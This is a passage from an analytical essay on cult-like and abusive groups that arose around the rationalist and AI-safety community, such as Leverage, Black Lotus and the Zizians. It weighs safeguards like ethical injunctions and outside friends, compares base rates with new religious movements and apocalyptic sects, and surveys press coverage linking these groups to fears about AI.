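Ignoring tiny probabilities altogether would not settle the matter either. According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that doing so does not defeat the case for putting the far future first. Few people who worry about AI think the danger itself is tiny, and Blume's cleverer friends put the chance of extinction at about 60 per cent. But the chance that one more recruit or one more unpaid evening will make the difference may be tiny.

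Philosophical work on tiny chances of enormous value gives a group less licence to demand sacrifices than its members might suppose. Every known theory of how to weigh such chances has some ugly consequence, so if a woman refuses to sacrifice her health for a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world, her friends can't prove she is wrong. These theories are also mostly about which prospect is better, not what somebody must do, and Beckstead and Thomas do not claim that people ought always to choose the best prospect. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which treats fanaticism as an unsolved problem for large finite values as well as infinite ones, allows for the same distinction. It might be better to give every future generation a small gain than to give one's own a large one, and still be permissible to choose the second.

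### Rules that no argument may override

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* in October 2008, long before the violence. He argued that people have evolved to believe they are acting for others while they serve themselves. A revolutionary may sincerely despise a corrupt ruler, take his place and become just as corrupt without having planned it. Yudkowsky therefore recommended "ethical injunctions", rules against doing certain things even when you believe they are right.

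Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each consider killing somebody for the greater good. One of them would be right to do it, and one in a hundred of the others wrongly convince themselves that they would be. About 101 people then conclude that they should kill, and 100 of them are mistaken. Anyone who reaches this conclusion should therefore think it very probably wrong, even if she can't find the flaw.

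Someone might account for their own fallibility in the calculation and go ahead if acting still seems right. Yudkowsky objects that the mind making this correction is the same one that may have gone wrong, and that people who argue themselves out of a moral rule nearly always end up with a more lenient one.

The forum's wiki entry *Ethical injunction* also argues that murderers confess to a priest only because they trust him never to report them. If priests reported murders, murderers would stop confessing, and priests would have nothing to report. Similarly, a researcher will tell a colleague about her panic attacks only if she is sure he would not use them against her, even to save the world.

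Following an absolute rule can have bad consequences. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water, which the German nuclear programme needed. A watchman found them on board and agreed to ignore them because he thought they were hiding from the Gestapo. They didn't warn him, for fear of endangering the mission, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky, who uses this example, could not bring himself to condemn them, although they broke a rule very like the one he was defending.

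Somebody also has to choose the rules. An early reader pointed out that a group could just as easily protect a rule against questioning its leader. One answer is to protect only rules that forbid harming people and that outsiders would recognise too.

There is little evidence that injunctions work, since someone who obeys one and hurts nobody leaves no record. Yudkowsky's essays on the subject are part of the Sequences, and they did not prevent what happened on the community's fringes. Brennan only suggests that rationalists consider talking about injunctions more, which would take little effort. A rule is probably more useful to someone who has repeated it for years than to someone who looks it up when she is already tempted.

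### Trusting an insider instead of the experts

Rationalists had a good reason to distrust experts, who had mostly ignored the danger of AI. But deciding that the authorities are wrong about something so important doesn't make a person's own judgment better than theirs. If she realises this, she may look for somebody who seems to understand more. Jessica Taylor told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

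A person who replaces an established expert usually has fewer checks on him. A doctor has rivals, a licensing board and patients who can go elsewhere, whereas Dill's followers relied on his reading of other people's motives. Someone who worried about AI early deserves some attention on AI, but this is very weak evidence that he understands marriage or depression. Brennan observes that rationalists were most clearly right about events in the outside world, not about human nature.

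Many effective altruists defer to more experienced ones, and Brennan thinks the worst result is some poorly thought-out opinions about charities. Deference does more damage when followers defer to someone who wants something from them, or when they act on that person's theories in their private lives.

Brennan recommends belonging to several social groups and ideally having several friends who are not rationalists. Before accepting an idea because everybody seems to believe it, a member should either check the argument or ask an outsider they did not meet through the group. People judge whether a belief is reasonable partly by what those around them believe, so someone with four convinced friends and no critics can mistake nonsense for common knowledge. One interviewee judged whether a project was a cult by whether its members regularly left the house, and the office if there was one.

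The evidence for this safeguard is suggestive. Researchers at Leverage could get meals, transport, romance and even help with their post from within the project, and some who left found themselves helpless outside it. The Zizians tended to disappear from the internet before they appeared in the news. But people may also withdraw from their friends because they are becoming unwell or have adopted beliefs that embarrass them, so isolation can be a result of the trouble as well as a cause.

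Outside friends may also be wrong. In early 2020, many would have told a rationalist to stop fussing about Covid. Friends can push a member further into the group, too. People from Leverage found they had to justify or apologise for their group at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer. Brennan therefore asks friends to keep having normal conversations with a member and not to attack the group or make her defend it, though this is hard for someone who thinks a friend is in danger.

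### Secrets that hide their own justification

Some information is dangerous, and a laboratory that worked out how to make a deadlier virus would be right to keep the method secret. But the evidence that would justify the secrecy is usually secret too. A junior researcher who hears that her colleagues' results are too dangerous to share can't tell whether they have discovered something important or nothing at all, because she sees no results in either case.

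Taylor thinks this happened at MIRI. She writes in *Occupational Infohazards* that the institute asked a great deal of its staff and donors because of its potential impact, but withheld the information they needed to judge that impact or whether the secrecy was necessary. In practice, she says, people had to submit to the personal authority of its leaders. She also says that secrecy breeds suspicion, because keeping information from colleagues makes more sense if their motives are bad. She began to wonder whether her own motives were bad.

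Secret knowledge can be tested without being made public. Taylor mentions the mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries who kept their methods secret and used them to win duels. Each contestant set problems for the other, and a man who solved equations his rival could not had shown that he knew something without revealing what it was. She complains that people who hinted at dangerous knowledge of AI never used it to win a bet or an argument. A modern group could give sealed predictions to a third party, or let two outside experts examine its work in confidence.

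Each reviewer is another person who might leak the secret, and a successful demonstration would show competitors that the thing can be done, which may be the most useful hint they could get. Someone who thinks the knowledge could end the world might reasonably refuse to take these risks, though others might then have good reason to doubt his claims.

It would be much easier to limit what a group may keep secret. A group may need to withhold a dangerous technical recipe, but that doesn't justify silence about sleepless colleagues or the side effects of a psychological technique. Leverage's teams kept their research from one another, so they could not warn each other about either. Some information about members must stay private, but concern for privacy also kept the allegations against Dill out of the report that CFAR's leaders relied on.

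### Repairing oneself as a duty

If humanity's survival depends on a few people's work, anything that makes them work badly becomes a moral problem. Brennan describes rationalists who are acutely aware that depression, trauma or procrastination is keeping them from preventing extinction and would do anything to fix these problems. Many cannot do technical research and have found no other way to help, so they work on themselves.

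A person who looks for faults in her own motives will always find one, so the search has no natural end. She may see her reluctance to continue as another fault. This is especially bad for somebody with scrupulosity. A guided conversation may calm her fears for an evening, but she needs another when they return. LaSota had reasoned her way to something similar when she let a near-stranger question her about her sexuality in case she was a danger to the world.

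Brennan also blames the conversations themselves, and thinks five hours of emotional processing can make any conflict, however small, feel profoundly important and impossible to solve. People whose relationship with a group consists mostly of discussing psychology and social dynamics should be cautious. They should be alarmed if the discussions last many hours and displace other activities, are mostly about members' feelings, or are tense and no fun.

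Brennan also advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. The best evidence for this comes from *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*. Its anonymous writer knew people outside Leverage who had tried charting with a coach from its sister company and said it had helped them greatly. Some members who had done a lot of charting said it had left them dissociated and fragmented, in ways they found difficult to reverse. Members used the same technique but did far more of it, often with people they worked and lived with. The reports don't show which of these differences mattered.

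CFAR is a rough comparison to Leverage. According to Brennan, it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and it was never nearly as dysfunctional as Leverage, although Salamon's criticisms of CFAR's debugging still apply.

Separating work, housing and therapy is expensive. Leverage's researchers saved a good deal of rent by sharing a building, and an outside therapist charges by the hour and may never have heard of the fears that trouble her client. Separating all three also seems unnecessary. Benton House combined work and housing without obvious harm, but its residents did not act as one another's therapists. If a group can separate only one, it should probably be therapy, because a colleague who knows a woman's worst fears about herself has a power over her that a colleague who only lives with her does not.

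Brennan also suggests weakening the duty. The community could tell newcomers honestly how likely they are to get a job in AI safety, and stop treating people as uncool, or their lives as pointless, if they do something else. The field would lose some recruits, a few of whom might have been useful. The movement would also lose some of its glamour, which Brennan suspects attracts people who want an authority to perfect them and then give them a part in the plan to save humanity.

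### When everything matters

One of Brennan's interviewees remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that you meant to let your comrades down. Such conversations make more sense if the group really is humanity's best hope. Taking the chip may show selfishness, which will erode trust and slow the research that may decide whether anybody survives.

Brennan advises believing a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. Ten independent steps that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 35 per cent chance of all being true. The links between a chip and extinction are far weaker. If there are five, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being true, the whole chain has a one-in-100,000 chance. But someone who multiplies that by eight billion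 lives gets an expected loss of 80,000 lives, and the chip seems to matter again. Doubting the chain is therefore not enough for a person who also accepts the expected-value argument without reservation.

A goal that the group either achieves or doesn't can interrupt this distortion. Brennan points out that the real work of saving the world consists of filling in forms, making small changes to code and testing which of two posts gets more attention, and that it is hard to feel like Superman while doing it. The evidence is the contrast between groups with practical goals, such as Benton House and Leverage's more practical teams, and teams that mainly studied their own members. However, the group must not be able to fool itself easily about whether it has met the goal. CFAR kept a technique if it seemed to make workshop participants happier and better off. This is better than no test, but it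 is a weak one because people often feel better after any weekend of friendly attention.

Testable goals have a more serious drawback for people who work on AI. Nobody can yet check whether a method would control a machine far cleverer than its makers, so a group that insists on visible progress will tend to move towards problems that give quick results. Richard Ngo warns of this in his history of alignment research. In his view, proposals for supervising very powerful systems gave way to engineering that made existing models more useful, and the result differed little from what somebody trying to advance AI would have done. A group could avoid some of this by keeping its speculative research while also giving its members something practical to do, as Blume did with the computers at Benton House.

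### Somewhere else to go

Elizabeth Van Nostrand ended her remarks to Brennan about who feels able to leave a group by saying, "There isn't a substitute for a good BATNA." BATNA, a term from negotiation theory, stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which is what you are left with if you walk away. A woman with three months' rent in the bank and a sister with a spare room can refuse a six-hour debugging session more easily than a housemate who has neither and must consider the consequences of refusing.

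Unlike most safeguards, savings don't depend on anyone reasoning well. They help a member who half believes the group is right and wants two weeks away to think. The evidence for this is mostly Van Nostrand's observation and the contrasting accounts of living in Leverage's building.

The people who most need savings are the least likely to have any. Many members of the dysfunctional groups were unemployed, ill or estranged from their families, in one of the most expensive places in America. Brennan soundly advises people with nowhere else to go to be cautious about joining a high-demand group, but that group may be the only one offering them a room. One interviewee thought early rationalists had helped struggling newcomers to become independent, then "pulled the ladder up behind them". Brennan isn't sure, and thinks the community still supports many people and fails many others.

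Organisations could provide some of this security themselves, through longer notice periods or an emergency fund that people can draw on without their leader's approval. This would take money from research, and a few people would use it to leave over trivial disagreements. But because people could leave more easily, several departures at once would give the organisation an early sign of trouble.

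### If the stakes are real

A believer could reply that this caution is a luxury when humanity may die out within a few years. On this view, people should work harder than they would at an ordinary job, put up with discomfort and keep some secrets, as soldiers and codebreakers do in wartime.

People who expect a crisis soon have a reason to work long weeks, provided that they can bear it. Someone who works 80 hours a week for five years puts in about 20,000 hours, compared with more than 11,000 for someone who works 45 hours a week. But someone who works 80 hours a week and collapses after two years has put in only about 8,000. A group can find out whether its members can bear the hours only if they feel free to admit that they can't.

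High stakes also make mistakes more harmful. If a slightly better plan would save thousands of lives, then so would a critic who finds a flaw in the plan, or a night's sleep that lets a researcher notice the flaw herself. A group that uses this reasoning to justify overwork but ignores it when deciding whether to listen to outside critics is applying it only when convenient.

People disagree about how high the stakes are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for an AI catastrophe are weak, causes such as poverty and global health become relatively more attractive. Thorstad adds that pessimism about the future can weaken the case for fighting any one danger, because a humanity that survives a plague may soon die of something else. He re-examined the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1 per cent. Under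 one model, the original estimate was $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Assuming a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century raised it to between $7,100 and $20,000, whereas the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. If a group treats doubt as disloyalty, its members will not raise arguments like these.

Richard Ngo advises people who still think the danger is real to become emotionally, socially and financially independent enough to think clearly. He says they should also state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can hold them accountable if those beliefs prove false, and choose as if deciding for many people in their position. A single group that cuts its members off from critics might happen to have a good leader, but a hundred such groups would not all have one. He accepts that following this rule strictly will sometimes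 mean missing a real opportunity to do good, but thinks people should lean towards it anyway because it makes them easier to trust.

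## Does the belief predict such groups?

A group that thinks it may decide humanity's fate has many ways to reason itself into harming its own members. How often such groups do so is a separate question. The closest thing to a systematic study of the rationalist cases is Brennan's, from August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups including Black Lotus, Leverage and the Zizians, spoke to others who knew the community's early years, and asked what day-to-day life had been like.

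Most of the interviewees stressed that beliefs were the core of the trouble, though isolation and personal conflict made it worse. They rejected the view, common among academics, that the beliefs were only excuses for coercion. But these beliefs were mostly about other people: at Leverage they concerned contagious demons, at Black Lotus hidden selfishness, and among the Zizians how to respond to threats. None of them requires expecting humanity to die out, and most people who expect that don't hold them.

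Brennan gives the fear of extinction a less direct role. People who think AI will soon kill everybody, and who lack the skills to do anything about it, may attach themselves to any project that seems able to help. Some collect rejections or move from one small grant to the next, and the unlucky ones end up in a dysfunctional group. On this account, the belief explains why people join and put up with so much, but not why one group teaches them to program and another teaches them to fear demons.

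Ten interviews can show how a group went wrong, but not how often groups do. They include only a few people from each group, and Brennan had no similar groups outside the community for comparison. The interviewees may also have overstated how much their beliefs influenced them. Rationalists admire people who act on their ideas, so they are likely to look for an idea behind whatever they did. A former member might find it easier to say that a theory misled him than that he was lonely and enjoyed the attention.

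### Five groups side by side

The table compares the four troubled cases with Benton House.

| | Leverage Research | Circle around MIRI and CFAR | Black Lotus | Zizians | Benton House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-at-stake framing | Yes, about civilisation in general | Yes, about AI | Little | Yes, about AI and animals | Yes, about extinction |
| Dominant leader | Partly | No single one | Yes | Disputed | No |
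| Shared housing | Many members | No common house | At the festival | Boats, then trucks | Yes |
| Secrecy | Strict, even between teams | Strict at MIRI | Little reported | Yes, about infohazards | Little reported |
| Inward-looking psychology | Intense in some teams | Some | Intense | Intense | Little |
| Drugs | Little reported | Some, extent disputed | Yes, with reported pressure | LSD charges, unproven | Little reported |
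| Vulnerable members | Some | Some | Some | Many | Some |
| Outside goals | In some teams | Research and workshops | Building the camp | Few after the boats | Jobs, papers, computers |
| Outcome | Very bad for three to five of about 45, by its own count | Several breakdowns, cause disputed | Allegations of abuse | Six violent deaths, no verdicts | No known harm |

Benton House shows that the belief is not enough to ruin a group, and Black Lotus makes it doubtful that the belief is necessary. The belief may still make abuse more likely, but five groups are too few to settle that.

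The amount of inward-looking psychology in a group best matches how the group turned out. Benton House had little, the three groups with the worst records had a great deal, and the circle around MIRI and CFAR fell somewhere in between. Shared housing predicts the outcomes poorly, since the healthiest group had the most of it. All five groups had vulnerable members, so that alone doesn't explain the differences between them.

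Even the good match may be luck. If someone filled in the eight rows above the outcome by tossing a coin for each yes or no, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that Benton House differed from all four other groups in at least one row. The entries also depend on people who already knew how the groups had turned out. Benton House had conversations at all hours, and if it had ended badly, former residents might now describe those conversations the way people describe Leverage's.

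### How many groups should one expect?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Abuse, bad workplaces and even murder happen everywhere, but people talk about them more when they come with an unusual philosophy. Testing this requires the number of such groups, the size of the community they came from, and comparable figures for another community.

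The first number is Brennan's count of half a dozen strange groups. For the number of people, the forum post *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* collects estimates for the rationalist and effective altruist communities together, since they overlap so much. Only 588 people answered the 2023 LessWrong survey, while Yudkowsky had 178,000 Twitter followers, many of whom presumably just liked reading him. The post estimates that about 10,000 people are at least loosely involved, then doubles that to 20,000 to be generous.

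The obvious comparison is with new religious movements, scholars' term for most of what the public calls cults. *Cults of America* (Stark, 1979) analysed 501 groups from an encyclopedia of American religions. A later encyclopedia article, *New Religious Movements*, puts the number of religious groups in the United States at more than 2,000, about half of them formed since 1960. It adds that including New Age groups would make the total far higher.

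| What is counted | Groups | People | Groups per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange rationalist groups, smaller estimate of the community | 6 | 10,000 | 600 |
| The same groups, larger estimate | 6 | 20,000 | 300 |
| The same groups, if 100,000 people have ever passed through | 6 | 100,000 | 60 |
| Groups in Stark's study, whole US population | 501 | 225 million | 2 |
| US religious groups formed since 1960, whole population | 1,000 | 300 million | 3 |
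| The same groups, if 1 American in 100 might ever join one | 1,000 | 3 million | 330 |

Comparing the first and fifth rows makes rationalists look nearly two hundred times as likely as other Americans to form strange groups, but the second and last rows are almost equal. Most of the difference between these comparisons comes from a guess that one American in a hundred might ever join such a group. Some adjustment of this kind is fair, because the whole population includes infants and people content with conventional religion, while the rationalist community consists of adults who went looking for unusual ideas.

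The two counts were also made differently. An encyclopedist lists groups that have a name and some public presence. Brennan, as an insider, knows of groups that an outsider would never hear about, and left some of them unnamed for privacy. If someone had counted the rest of America's strange groups the same way, including every house where six friends had stopped seeing anyone else, the total might be many times larger.

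The sociologist Eileen Barker's chapter *New Religious Movements*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia article, shows how much such totals depend on definitions. INFORM, an information service on new religions, had more than 2,600 groups in its files, most of which might count as new religious movements. Another scholar, who left out groups devoted to human potential, had information on nearly 1,000 in America. Leverage would probably have been on only the first list. Barker also warns that high turnover makes it hard to count people, since some movements count everyone who ever took a course. The rationalist figures have the same problem, because the six groups formed over about fifteen years, during which many people joined and left the community.

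Deaths are easier to count. According to the encyclopedia article, fewer than two dozen groups since the 1970s have been involved in killings or suicides with multiple deaths, which is at most about 1 in 100 of the groups now active in the United States. Among Brennan's half-dozen groups, the rate is one in six. If each group had a 1.2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one such case among six would be about 7 per cent. That is roughly one in every fourteen communities with six strange groups, and journalists would write about that community rather than the other thirteen.

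Counting more groups makes the rate at which rationalists form them look more unusual, and a violent one less surprising. Brennan says the community keeps producing small circles that talk for hours behind drawn curtains, and that these are mostly a harmless waste of time. If there have been sixty of them, rationalists form intense groups at a remarkable rate, but the chance that at least one would be violent is about 50 per cent.

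The deaths can also be compared with the ordinary homicide rate, which in the United States is about 6 per 100,000 people a year. If half of the 20,000 live there, one would expect about nine killings among them in fifteen years, or perhaps three or four given that they tend to be well off. By this measure, six deaths do not make the whole community unusually violent, especially as four of the dead were outsiders. But if the charges are true, a circle of perhaps a dozen people killed those four in just over two years, which is so far above any normal rate that the community's average is a poor guide to a group as small as the Zizians.

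The interviewee was right that strange groups attract more notice. *New Religious Movements* explains that reporters are much more likely to mention a criminal's religion if it is unfamiliar than if the criminal is Presbyterian. They also widely cover rumours of mass suicide, as they did with Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas, but rarely report it when nothing happens. Rationalists also attract notice by writing so much. Leverage's former members wrote essays of many thousands of words, which people bullied in a sales team or yoga class seldom do.

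Still, the groups are real, however much attention they get. Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians all came out of a community about the size of a small town, and I would be surprised to find three groups like them in most towns. The rate of such groups seems more likely to be moderately raised than to be normal or hundreds of times higher than normal. But a raised rate would not show that fear for humanity's future was the cause, since rationalists differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

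### Movements that expected the end

Religious history offers a larger sample of people who thought the world was about to end. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher, persuaded tens of thousands of Americans that Christ would return in the 1840s, and his followers finally settled on 22 October 1844. When the day passed, most of them left the movement. A minority decided the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. The Seventh-day Adventists, who now number more than 20 million, grew out of this minority. *New Religious Movements* cites the Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses as evidence that apocalyptic belief does not by itself lead to violence.

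The Branch Davidians, an Adventist offshoot that began in 1929, already expected the end of the world when David Koresh took over. They had lived in relative obscurity for more than fifty years, and the belief had done little visible harm. Koresh rebuilt the group around his own authority, and in 1989 he announced that he must father children with women in the community, some of them legally minors. Families and former members complained to the authorities. In February 1993 federal agents raided the group's home near Waco, Texas, and the members took this for the start of the apocalypse. That belief made them much harder to persuade to surrender during the siege that followed, and 74 of them died in a fire on 19 April.

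The best-known study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers joined the group, posing as believers. They reported that when nothing happened, the believers became more convinced and began to seek converts. This finding helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many readers have concluded that people who expect the end of the world can't be argued out of it, even after their prediction fails.

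In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed papers to argue that nearly the opposite happened. Martin and her followers had been seeking converts for months before the date, and soon afterwards she recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and on the decisive night he told a leading believer, the physician Charles Laughead, that he was losing his faith and begged for help. Laughead responded by explaining why he could not let himself doubt, and the book used his conviction as evidence.

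Kelly adds that later researchers mostly failed to find the effect in other groups, and that reviews of failed prophecy suffer from survivorship bias, because a movement that collapses leaves fewer traces for scholars to study. By this account, a disappointed group usually falls apart. Laughead's speech, though Riecken prompted it, still shows how a person can have reasons to keep believing that have nothing to do with evidence. "I've cut every bridge. I've turned my back on the world," he said, and he had just lost his job over the prophecy.

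Rationalists had relied on *When Prophecy Fails* too. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted that the book was a source for Yudkowsky's essay on "evaporative cooling", the idea that a group grows more extreme after a setback because its doubters leave first. The commenter also found it ironic that, given Kelly's findings, the psychologists had campaigned to spread their own prediction after it failed. The essay has lost some of its evidence, though evaporative cooling could still happen even if Martin's group didn't show it.

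The Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest case for a link between apocalyptic belief and violence. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that followers in good standing would survive the apocalypse, and they lived in communes under his absolute authority. Like many rationalists, his recruits tended to be young and well educated. But believers who expect to be saved may want to hasten the end, while people who expect AI to kill everyone, including them, have a strong reason to delay it.

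In their master's thesis, *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (2012), Taylor and Struve tried to measure which features go with violence by scoring about fifty movements from 0 to 5 on ten features. (This Taylor is David, an air force officer, not the former MIRI researcher.) Apocalyptic teaching averaged 3.75 among the eight violent groups and 0.82 among the rest. Isolation and strict demands on members showed gaps of about the same size.

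They admit that the scoring was subjective. They also set the scale by comparing each movement with four examples, three of them notorious for violence, so a group could score highly partly because it resembled groups already known to be violent. Even a strong association can be a poor predictor. If 1 new movement in 100 turns violent, and apocalyptic teaching is four or five times as common among the violent ones as among the rest, then only about 4 in 100 apocalyptic movements turn violent.

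### When expecting the end turns violent

Scholars have therefore looked for combinations of causes. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter emphasises isolation, a grandiose and paranoid leader, total control over members, and authorities who fail to act early. John Hall and his colleagues put more weight on the conflict between a group and its opponents. The sociologist David Bromley describes a quarrel that escalates in stages until one side concludes that it cannot coexist with the other. *Violence and new religions* (Cimino 2002) reports that Bromley considers violence hard to predict from objective measures, because it depends on whether the group feels under attack.

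In Bromley's model, most quarrels never get that far, because each side can contest the matter, accommodate the other or retreat. Leverage's troubles ended in a retreat, when Anders dissolved the project and people moved away. LaSota's doctrine of never yielding ruled out both accommodation and retreat, so its followers could only fight. That doctrine would be dangerous even in a group with no opinion about AI, because it could escalate an ordinary dispute, such as one over unpaid rent.

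The kind of apocalypse a group expects matters too. According to *New Religious Movements*, believing that people help to prepare a better world tends to make a group patient, while believing that the present order is beyond redemption and about to be destroyed sets it against everybody else. Most people who work on AI safety are closer to the patient kind, since they need companies and governments to cooperate and hope to persuade them. LaSota, by contrast, thought that nearly everyone was evil at the core. Very short timelines could push a more ordinary group in her direction, because patience makes little sense if only a year or two remains.

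### Other catastrophes

Far more people have feared nuclear war than have feared AI. In June 1982 as many as a million of them gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them went home to ordinary lives. But some people who feared nuclear war belonged to high-demand groups, such as the Church Universal and Triumphant. In 1990 thousands of its members gathered by underground shelters in Montana after their leader warned of a Soviet attack. Taylor and Struve class the church as nonviolent.

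Fear for the environment has a worse exception in the Order of the Solar Temple, which combined occult ritual with predictions of ecological disaster. It moved its headquarters to Quebec in the 1980s because its leaders thought the province was relatively safe. The group had about 500 members in 1989, and 75 people in it died in murders and suicides between 1994 and 1997. Hundreds of millions of people take climate change seriously, so a single group is weak evidence that the fear itself is dangerous. The leaders' secret initiations and talk of a "transit" to another realm are much more likely causes of the deaths.

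These comparisons test only half of the belief that the world is at stake. The marchers in Central Park thought humanity was in danger, but they didn't think their own small group would decide the outcome. The physicists at Los Alamos who built the first atomic bomb are a closer match. They lived together behind a fence, kept secrets from their families, and believed the war might depend on them. The laboratory was a high-demand group, yet it did not turn into anything like Leverage. It had a goal that would visibly succeed or fail, the army supervised it, and everyone expected to leave when the war ended.

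The rationalist community itself provides the most direct comparison. If only half of a community of 20,000 believed the world was at stake, and the harmful groups had 200 members, all from that half, 98 per cent of the believers still joined no such group. Brennan says that most rationalists adjust well to how dull saving the world is. A 2 per cent risk could be many times the normal one, so the belief may still make joining more likely, but anyone who assumes that a worried colleague is on the way to joining a cult will nearly always be wrong.

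### Rival explanations

The community may simply attract people who are easy to exploit, since its promises appeal most to those with serious problems. It is also unusually willing to take people in. A forum thread, *Weird Internet Communities*, quotes a 2017 essay by the rationalist Sarah Constantin, who described "unconditional tolerance of weirdos" as a core value in Berkeley and called the community a haven for outcasts. That tolerance is attractive, but it also admits people whom other communities had good reason to expel, and several had already expelled Dill.

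Vulnerability can't be the whole explanation, since Mike Blume was vulnerable too and did well at Benton House. It isn't fully separate from the belief, because the hope of saving the world may be part of what attracts vulnerable people. Education offers little protection. Barker reports that recruits to the better-known new religions in the West were disproportionately white, middle-class and well educated, which also fairly describes LessWrong.

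The Bay Area itself may also help explain these groups. California had about a tenth of the country's people but a third of the groups in Stark's study, though Nevada and New Mexico had even more for their size. Brennan points to the region's long interest in the inner workings of the mind, from the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the coast, to Circling, a practice in which people discuss how they feel about one another as they talk. High rents also push people into shared houses and make it expensive to leave them.

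The pattern of cases fits this explanation. About half the respondents to the LessWrong survey lived outside the United States, but all the troubled groups in the table took shape around the Bay Area. Leverage started in Brooklyn but went wrong in Oakland. However, the people most committed to saving the world also moved to the Bay Area, because the jobs were there, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of the place from that of their commitment.

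Charismatic leadership explains Black Lotus well, but it explains Leverage much less well because the worst behaviour there came from people below the leader. *New Religious Movements* points out that Billy Graham and Martin Luther King were highly charismatic and showed no tendency to violence. According to the article, the greater risk comes from leaders who withdraw from their followers to seem mysterious, and so stop hearing when they are wrong, or who invent crises to keep followers dependent.

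Perhaps rationalists belong to a wider world of unorthodox ideas. Barker draws on the sociologist Colin Campbell's idea of the "cultic milieu", a loose population of seekers who move easily between groups and pass ideas along. Somebody who has learned that the experts were wrong about AI may wonder what else they are wrong about. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes the "postrationalists", former rationalists and effective altruists disillusioned with the movement. One of them wears the owl of Minerva round his neck and bracelets for Odin's two ravens.

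This explanation fits Leverage particularly well. The bodywork that led to talk of demons came from an energy healer and had no connection with AI or with Anders's plan to fix civilisation. Any group of curious people in Oakland could have met the same healer, but most would have tried a session or two and gone back to work. Leverage's researchers thought they might be making one of the most important discoveries in history, and they kept going after colleagues fell ill.

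Jessica Taylor gave the most deflating explanation in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She had concluded from her reading and from people she knew in management that normal corporations often damage their employees' mental health, sometimes to the point of trauma, and that people have good reason to call start-ups cults. She thought the details of a workplace mattered more than whether anyone called it normal or a cult. Her evidence is thin, but the comparison has some merit. Brennan describes what became of Leverage as "Workplace Harassment With New Age Characteristics", and an ambitious start-up might also badly hurt several of its staff. But the comparison with ordinary workplaces does not explain the cleansing meditations or the killings.

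The spread of fear about AI could help test these explanations against one another. Many people who now expect AI to endanger humanity have never read the Sequences, don't live in California and don't try to "debug" their friends' thinking. If the belief is a major cause, small abusive groups should begin to appear among them at roughly the rate seen in Berkeley. If such groups keep appearing mainly around the Bay Area, among people who often analyse one another, the place and its customs are probably the larger cause.

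## What the groups did to the credibility of AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Groups like Leverage and the Zizians could have harmed the field by making outsiders trust its warnings less and by driving away recruits and donors. People in the field might also hide its problems to protect its reputation, which would be the hardest effect to measure because there would be no record of what they didn't say.

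### From a private worry to a news story

For years, the people who asked whether the community was producing cults were mostly those who knew it. Some of them already had this worry about MIRI when Taylor joined in 2015, as she recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Bloomberg brought the subject to general readers in March 2023 with a report on psychological harm. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of the field, returned to it in September 2025 in *The Rationality Trap*. Longterm Wiki's *AI Panic News* reposts part of the essay, which opens with Taylor's breakdown.

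By then the shoot-out in Vermont had made the Zizians famous. Some right-wing accounts first announced that an illegal immigrant had killed a border agent, and had no explanation ready when the suspects turned out to be programmers who were in the country legally. Eleven days after the shooting, Max Read offered one in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*. He wrote that rationalism doesn't necessarily lead people to fight the state, but that it has been a breeding ground for groups that are cult-like at best. LessWrong wants members who are curious, collaborative and open to new ideas. Read thought this described someone who feels inadequate, wants friends and can be talked into anything by clever arguments.

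Christopher Beam's investigation for the New York Times followed in July 2025, and other outlets retold it. In 2026 Andy Ngo published a book, *The Zizians: Inside a Trans Death Cult*. Newsbeast's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ*, a Greek report on the book, cites a 2022 court statement in which LaSota said the cleverest people she knew had told her of a global emergency caused by AI researchers' neglect of ethics and the future. So LaSota herself connected her outlook with the community's warnings.

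Members of the group reject much of the coverage. Michelle Zajko complained that journalists had portrayed them as "Satan's lapdogs, the devil, and the Manson family all rolled into one", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

### How outlets connected the Zizians to fear of AI

Journalists agreed that the Zizians worried about AI, but disagreed about how the group related to other people who share that worry. *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* (Byron, 2025) appeared in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine. Al-Sibai's *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* and the California Sun podcast episode *Christopher Beam on how AI safety birthed a killing spree* (2025) both drew on Beam's investigation. *The rationalist murders* appeared in New Humanist, a British magazine, and Leslie writes the newsletter The Ruffian.

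| Source | How it connects the group to AI | Does it separate the group from the field? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Calls rationalism a "breeding ground" and notes its influence on AI research | Partly |
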